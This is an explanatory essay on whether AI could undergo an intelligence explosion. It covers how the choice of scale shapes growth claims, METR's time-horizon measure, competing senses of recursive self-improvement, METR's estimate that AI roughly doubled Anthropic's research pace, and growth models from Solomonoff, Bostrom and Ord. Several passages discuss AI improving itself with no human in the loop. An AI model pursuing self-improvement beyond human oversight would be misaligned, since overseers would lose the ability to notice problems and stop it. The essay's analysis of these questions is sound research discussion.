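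For example, let A = 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is the date at which A becomes infinite. When a thousandth of a year remains (about nine hours), A is 1,000 and its base-10 logarithm is 3. When a millionth of a year remains (about half a minute), A is 1,000,000 and its logarithm is 6. The logarithm grows far more slowly than A, but it also exceeds every finite value before T.

Growth that is merely faster than exponential may not remain so when the scale changes. If A = e^(e^t), its growth rate keeps rising, but its natural logarithm is e^t, which grows at a constant rate. So a forecaster who reports that AI progress has become faster than exponential is describing progress on a particular scale.

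The result helps Singularitarians less than it may seem to, because most of them expect a large, rapid but finite rise, not truly singular growth.

They can still use dates to describe such a rise without a unit of intelligence. Suppose that machines match an ordinary AI researcher in one March and surpass the best humans at virtually all tasks by the next. The rise took a year on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. S1 can therefore be definite about how soon and how fast, as long as people can recognize when machines reach each milestone. Without a scale, though, nobody can say whether the machines improved more in the last six months than in the first six.

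### When infinity means 100 per cent

The same improvement can be large on one measure and small on another. Engineers often describe a machine's reliability by its mean time between failures. A program that makes one mistake in every ten tasks is right 90 per cent of the time. If it improves to one mistake in a thousand, the average number of tasks between failures rises a hundredfold, but its accuracy rises only to 99.9 per cent. A program that never makes a mistake has an infinite time between failures, but its accuracy is only 100 per cent.

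Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics for this. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole gave an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used, unlike the infinity at the black hole's centre, which remains in any coordinates. Similarly, as a program approaches perfect accuracy, its mean time between failures approaches infinity, although nothing extraordinary happens to the program.

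Such a singularity could occur, because a program could get every question in a narrow field right. That would show that it had mastered the field, but not that it could do anything else.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known chart of AI progress uses a measure of this kind. METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this is not how long an agent can work by itself, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

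Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) sets out, they got this result by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The formula for a single model is

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β,

where p is the model's chance of success, h is its horizon, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is the chess model again, with a task in place of the opponent. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon has odds of ten to one on a one-hour task, and a model with a thousand-hour horizon has odds of a thousand to one.

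The same data can also show steady linear progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with methods from educational testing, which estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. The ability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so it can be rescaled for comparison. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's time-horizon estimates. Ability therefore rises roughly in a straight line when the horizon rises exponentially.

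The best defence of the horizon is that people already care about hours, unlike Elo points. An employer clearly gains from being able to hand over a ten-hour task instead of a one-hour task. But equal multiples of the horizon need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern as the present ones.

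The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would leave the doubling time unchanged because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount.

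By 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

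A longer horizon on tasks that a computer can score may also be weak evidence of ability at everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations are not METR's own measurements, and the internal data cover a different mix of tasks. Even so, a gap this large means that a model's time horizon always depends on the kind of work being measured.

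Ord warns that even an infinite METR horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of task in the benchmark, at any length, without failing. The model might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new experience, and another system might do the same tasks with far less compute or solve much harder ones.

### Two measures that disagree about 2026

A dispute in late 2026 shows that the apparent pace of AI progress can depend on the measure chosen. Developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Yet two indices of AI capability, one from METR and one from the research group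 Epoch AI, showed no change of pace at that time.

A different choice of scale cannot explain this. If an index were loss on another smooth scale, a sudden speed-up in loss would appear in the index at the same date. Unless noise is hiding the speed-up, the indices must respond to something besides loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, and that better use can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly says that large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success, greatly raised capability scores but barely affected loss. Someone who followed loss alone would have missed that improvement, and would then have seen an acceleration in 2026 that the indices do not show.

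### Thirty-three million times the hardware

Thorstad argues against multiples of intelligence by citing a much older trend, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts this to explain what they mean by intelligence, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate ability to design intelligent machines or the great powers that Singularitarians expect.

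Thorstad also argues that performance has risen far more slowly than hardware. A 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

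Ord's analysis weakens the evidence from chess and Go. The survey measured both in Elo points, and linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply measures that consistently rise exponentially, and wrote that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. Two candidates are the odds of winning and METR's horizon, which appeared the following year.

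These measures do not meet his other demand. A thousandfold rise in the odds of winning at chess has no obvious bearing on the ability to design a better machine, which has to grow for an explosion to continue. The Elo problem also does not affect the survey's results for weather and oil. Thorstad's objection to inferring intelligence from a transistor count stands, but his conclusion that intelligence itself grows slowly is too strong, since it depends on an agreed scale as much as the opposite conclusion does.

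### Quantities with a definite growth rate

Some quantities in AI research do have ratio scales, and algorithmic efficiency is the easiest to define. If a new training method reaches the same score as an old one with a thousandth of the computation, it is a thousand times more efficient at reaching that score, though the figure may differ for other scores. Greater efficiency can also multiply the available labour, since a company can run a thousand copies of a system on the chips that used to run one. Ord therefore says that models built on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He treats them as a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

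Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods run on it. A developer with ten times as many chips, and methods that are a hundred times as efficient, has a thousand times the effective compute. How much this improves performance depends on the task. Thorstad notes that leading scaling laws relate loss to compute by a power law. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers it by about 29 per cent. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave today's kinds of system unable to improve in fields where no program can score the answers, because so much recent progress has come from training on answers that a program can check.

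Research output is harder to count, because a tally of papers or code changes gives a trivial one the same weight as a breakthrough. The pace of research has a clearer meaning. If a laboratory with AI reaches in one year the level that its human researchers alone would have reached in ten, it is moving ten times as fast. This comparison works on any scale, because it depends only on when the laboratory reaches a given level. But nobody can observe the same laboratory without AI, so the multiple has to be estimated. Newsroom America mentions an estimate from METR that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Even an exact figure would measure the speed of research, not the intelligence of the systems it produces. If progress is heading for a plateau, a laboratory that moves ten times as fast will reach the same plateau sooner.

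## What counts as AI improving itself, and how far it happens now

A faster laboratory would matter much more to S1 if the AI it produced then made it faster still. Singularitarians call a loop of this kind recursive self-improvement, where "recursive" means that the result of each round feeds into the next. People use the phrase for at least four different things:

- Self-rewriting: a program changes its own code.
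- Self-training: a model learns from text that it, or an earlier version of it, has written.
- Successor design: an AI system designs and builds a better one, as in Good's argument.
- Assisted research: people at a laboratory use AI to speed up their research, which leads to better AI.

These can overlap, since an AI system that designed its successor might also write the successor's training text. But evidence for one may tell us little about the others. For example, a company can truthfully report that AI speeds up its research even if no program there has ever rewritten itself.

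### Seed AI and the inclusive sense

Yudkowsky's original idea was a "seed AI", a program that starts out modestly capable and then improves its own design. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he counted self-improvement as recursive only if it increased the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. A chess program that practises against itself gets better at chess but not at improving chess programs, because its learning procedure stays the same.

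Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the distinction into a formula:

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k), Φ(k)].

X(k) is whatever changes in round k, such as a model or the software around it. Φ(k) is the feedback on how well X(k) did. I(k) is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. Ordinary training changes X but leaves I fixed. The process becomes recursive when the improver also changes, so that the next round starts with a better one. Liu and colleagues point out that a series of better and better systems does not show that the process is recursive, because a fixed improver could have produced them all.

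A program also doesn't count as improving itself just because it rewrites its own code. Some computer viruses alter their code without becoming more capable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts them at the bottom of a three-level scale. Programs at the middle level improve within a fixed method and so run into diminishing returns. Programs at the top level get better at improving, and Zhang and colleagues write that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level.

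The strictest design for a self-rewriting program is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after proving that the change would be beneficial. Engineers who build self-rewriting programs today have dropped this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmarks and criteria devised by people to determine whether a new version is better than the old one.

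Ord uses the term much more widely, for any loop in which AI helps to make AI that is better at making AI, however much of the work people still do. This wider sense is useful because it describes how laboratories work and lets researchers measure the loop now, before AI research is fully automated. The argument for an explosion requires each generation of systems to contribute enough to the next, which can happen while people still do some of the work.

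The wider sense also makes the term much less informative. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and Kurzweil built his whole case on such feedback loops. If assisted research counts, it is no surprise that recursive self-improvement is happening, and the strength of the loop is what matters. The wider sense also drops the assumption that the process runs without human control. A seed AI improves itself at machine speed with nobody in between, whereas people in a laboratory can notice that something is wrong and stop. It is equivocation to report recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense and let the audience imagine a seed AI.

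Some developers now add a qualification to avoid this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight", a phrase that would be redundant if the term already implied that nobody was overseeing the process.

### What is the "self"?

In November 2026 the writer Eryk Salvaggio asked what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. It is a good question to ask about Anthropic, where a whole firm, with researchers, data centres and a great deal of money, improves the language model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that where we draw the boundary of the system affects what we think it can do. He also doubts that a closed system would improve for long. AI agents today are mostly copies of the same model, so they tend to converge on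 the same ideas, and he compares the result to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker.

The obvious reply is that a feedback loop needs no self. Early steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more steam engines. No engine improved itself, but the loop still had large effects. Salvaggio's own comparison supports this, because the noise builds up even though neither the microphone nor the loudspeaker is a self. If the word "self" misleads people, they can drop it, as Bostrom dropped "singularity", and talk about AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

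Salvaggio's point about boundaries still holds despite this reply. If the loop runs through a firm, every part of the firm that doesn't speed up may hold back the rest, and someone has to say which human contributions AI has taken over. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked AI agents to investigate them without seeing the papers. The human scientists who had submitted the papers then graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They kept going when an approach had plainly failed, and used feedback poorly. The experimenters concluded that agents could not learn by trial and error to choose hypotheses or to decide what evidence would settle a question.

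This is evidence against successor design, since an AI system that designs its own successor has to make these choices itself. It has much less bearing on assisted research, where people make the choices and AI does the engineering.

### Why training on one's own output need not be improvement

A language model can produce more text in a day than a person could read in a lifetime, but training a new model on that text won't necessarily make it better than the old one. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain why in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's text, and does so perfectly, is the same model again. Errors in learning would make it different, but nothing ensures that the difference is an improvement.

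A model trained on its predecessor's output may well lose some of what the predecessor had learned. Suppose a model uses a rare phrase in one sentence out of a thousand, and its successor learns from a thousand of its sentences. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37 per cent, and in that case the successor never learns the phrase and cannot pass it on. Rare facts and unusual styles can disappear in the same way over several generations, which researchers call model collapse.

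Even a small amount of fresh data from outside can prevent this. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, a share α of each generation's training data comes from the world, and the rest comes from the previous model. Each generation then keeps a fraction 1 − α of its predecessor's error. If α stays at a tenth, about 35 per cent of the original error remains after ten generations. The error can keep falling even if α shrinks towards zero. If α is a half in the first generation, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, only a hundredth of the original error remains after 99 generations, when fresh data make up 1 per cent of the training data. So the popular idea that AI must collapse once most text comes from machines is too strong.

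But a model that learns in this way only gets closer to the data it started from. For the model to go beyond that data, its developer needs some way to tell better outputs from worse ones. If a model can prove a certain kind of theorem once in a hundred attempts, a proof checker can throw away the 99 failures, and a model trained on the remaining proofs should succeed more often. The model wrote all its own training text, but the checker identified which attempts were right. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program can verify the answers.

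Without an outside check, results are much poorer. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model repeatedly criticized and revised its own answers, and the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In others, models without outside feedback often made their reasoning worse by revising it. When one model makes the proposals, sets the standard and judges the results, its scores can rise simply because it agrees with itself more.

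An automated laboratory that ran experiments and read its own instruments could discover its errors without human staff, so the outside check does not have to be a person. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without people from one that is cut off from evidence. The title of their paper says that the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit models such as programs and equations. Yet they write that developers have begun to build this into systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. Their argument therefore rules out an explosion from self-training alone, but not one in systems that have good ways to check their work.

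### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about assisted research comes from Anthropic, which reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR thought the figure was still significant. METR's *Notes* summarize his argument that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could get done.

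More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

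The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would inflate the multiple, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Counting unreleased models also makes a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see no change of pace apart from a single jump when the company announced Claude Mythos.

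METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. A simple calculation, taking 80 per cent of the increase over the old rate, suggests that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate. If the true multiple is 1.4, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

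Outsiders can't check this guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had money at stake.

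Even so, what Anthropic told different audiences gives some reason to believe METR. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was therefore more cautious than the evidence, the opposite of what one would expect from a company exaggerating to impress investors.

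The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

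These findings are evidence of recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense. If METR's guess about causes is right, AI contributed more to the pace in October 2026 than it had a year before, as we would expect if newer models were better at making AI. The findings do not show a seed AI or successor design, because people at Anthropic were still directing the research.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

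Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold to produce this doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra starts from effective compute, the product of hardware and methods. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose hardware and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. To double that total while hardware still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If methods had contributed twice as much as hardware to begin with, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three.

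Developing better methods also requires experiments, which run on chips. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour (L) and the compute for experiments (C) are equally important, so methods improve at a rate proportional to √(L × C). If C grows no faster than before, doubling that rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the same pace takes increasing work. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten times the labour, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

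The first step is simple arithmetic, but the second assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If labour had twice the weight of compute, tripling the rate would take only about five times the labour. The staff reports are also weak evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026 METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

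Cotra's reasoning also implies that if researchers need ten times the labour to move twice as fast, most of what AI adds to their work does not become progress. The rest may or may not be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and more investment in the organization.

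Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to say the reverse in a 29 November interview reported by The News International. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps to build its successors, which is close to Ord's sense, and a laboratory can depend heavily on such help without moving any faster than before. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be doing just enough to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or he may have been speaking loosely. An interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, so Google DeepMind's record supports assisted research without a clear acceleration. We can also infer little about the pace of research from the share of code that AI writes,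 since that share was high at both companies but only one of them reported a large change of pace.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss discussed earlier. Lower scores are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data. A recent model that scored about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expected further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

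Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the 2026 acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss would take five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the range OpenAI mentions, compared with about three years at the old rate.

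The curve is good evidence that progress in this kind of training has not stalled, as Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods. When the company solved the problem in early 2026, two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute took effect at nearly the same time.

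The earlier data make this explanation more plausible. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than three years of progress at the average rate before 2026, and nobody attributes that drop to AI systems doing research. Loss seems to fall in jumps, so a steep decline lasting less than a year could be another jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

OpenAI's figures alone do not support any sense of recursive self-improvement, because they record how well the models predict text and do not show who did the research. Pachocki did connect the two in a forecast, writing that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be close to successor design.

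### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The boldest recent forecast from outside the companies is the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. This milestone is essentially superintelligence, so the forecast is a version of S1 with a date.

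Others have reached similar dates by extending trends. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought in November 2026 that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away.

The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is presumably METR's estimate for Anthropic, which came out five days before the update. If so, the forecast is subject to the same uncertainties. The multiple could be 1.1 or 2.9, and the estimate relies on a guess about causes that outsiders can't check and a measure made up of well-specified tasks. The forecast also moves from the sense of recursive self-improvement that METR found, in which AI makes human researchers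 faster, to one in which AI can do without them. For that, AI has to become good at the work that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did badly, such as choosing what to investigate and recognizing when an idea has failed. Faster research might bring this about quickly, but a benchmark of tasks with clear answers gives little indication of when.

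## How fast growth must be to count as an explosion

If AI systems learn to carry on AI research without people, whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly one improvement leads to the next and on what "explosion" means. Some writers use the word for growth that would become infinite by a particular date, others for any rise too quick for people to keep up with. Growth can meet one definition without meeting the other, because growth towards infinity can be slow and very fast growth may never become infinite.

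### Three kinds of growth from one equation

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord starts from an equation that many models of recursive self-improvement borrow from economics:

dA/dt = k × A^r.

A is the capability of AI systems on some chosen scale, and dA/dt is the rate at which it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much the rate increases as A grows. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 1.74 if r is 0.8, by 2 if r is 1, and by 2.30 if r is 1.2.

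Let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per year, so A initially grows at 100 per cent a year. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant. (A reaches 2.7 after a year, rather than 2, because the growth compounds continuously.) If r is 0.8, the growth rate falls as A rises, reaching 50 per cent when A is 32, whereas if r is 1.2, it rises to 200 per cent by the same point.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
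|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | past every finite level |

The formulas behind the three columns are (1 + t/5)^5, e^t and 1/(1 − t/5)^5, where t is the time in years. The third formula divides by zero when t is 5. If r is 1, A doubles every 8.3 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. If r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 7.8 months and each later one is about 13 per cent shorter than the last, so infinitely many fit into five years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the equation produces it whenever r is greater than 1.

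According to Thorstad, most writers on the intelligence explosion mean hyperbolic growth, because exponential growth is often too slow for what they describe. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But the pace depends on k as well as r. If intelligence doubled every month, it would grow a thousandfold in ten months. And if r were 1.01 in the example above, A would take a hundred years to reach infinity, and after five years it would be 169, not far above the exponential's 148.

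A narrow band of growth lies between the second column and the third. If dA/dt = A × log A, with natural logarithms, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's results. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Such growth is still fast. If A starts at 2, it has 45 digits after five years.

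### Solomonoff's computer scientists

In the speed explosion, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all are complete in four years. This simplifies an older and more detailed model. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every four years, and that the pace of doubling was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the work of computer scientists, spending on machines would increase that number. When it had doubled, the doubling time would fall to two years. Each dollar would soon buy more artificial scientists, and the doubling time would fall again.

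The date of the infinity depends on the budget. If the first year's spending could buy as many artificial scientists as there were human ones, the community would become infinite in less than five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it would take less than 22 years. The wait would be less than five times as long because nearly all the growth comes from the feedback.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid before that point. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this relied on undiscovered technologies. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" but that growth of at least a hundredfold in about eleven years was very likely. A scientific community a hundred times as large might do a century's work in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving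 within twelve months.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed more than a dozen models and found that few people, if any, considered infinite progress plausible. He valued the models for making assumptions explicit and showing how much the results depend on them. He also pointed out that even slightly increasing returns are usually enough to make a model reach infinity. Because it is so easy to build a model that contains an explosion, the number of such models is weak evidence about the real world.

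### Bostrom's eighteen months

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* has a simpler form:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's work does.

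Most tools are very far from a crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter on LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, this saves about 0.05 per cent of their working time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast, and the feedback loop is too weak for anyone to notice.

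In Bostrom's example, outside effort stays constant and the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months until the crossover. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one more unit. After the crossover, the system adds its own effort in proportion to its intelligence. According to Thorstad, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months of the crossover, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

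One equation that fits these assumptions, and comes very close to these dates, is

dI/dt = c × (1 + I) × I.

I is the system's intelligence, which is 1 at the crossover. In the bracket, 1 stands for the outside effort and I for the system's own. The final factor of I comes from dividing by recalcitrance, which is 1/I. The constant c is 0.0385 per month, the value at which intelligence doubles every 18 months when outsiders do all the work.

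Nearly everything depends on the recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, showed that if it is constant, the same feedback gives only exponential growth, and that if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles down to a straight line. The equation above can be used to compare the three cases, with the same effort and the same recalcitrance at the crossover:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Time to reach 1,000 |
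|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | infinite | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 3 | about 13 years |
| Rises with intelligence (I) | 2.1 | about 2,150 years |

At the crossover, the system improves at the same rate in all three cases, so an observer who measured only that rate could not tell whether the next thousandfold gain would take a year and a half or two thousand years.

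Benthall overstates his case when he complains that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6* lists several routes to greater intelligence, such as better diet and drugs, for which Bostrom expected recalcitrance to rise. But he thought it would probably fall for machines. Thorstad disputes the reading of computing history behind the worked example, in which capability doubled while effort stayed constant.

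### Improvement comes in rounds

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain feeds back instantly. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. Someone has to design a new AI system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time.

This changes whether A becomes infinite. If r = 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then in continuous time A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, and each adds the square of the current A, then A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. As in the fixed-step models of Bellina and colleagues, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period.

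Growth in rounds can still be singular, meaning that it passes every finite level before some finite date, but only if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that this happens if, and only if, two conditions hold:

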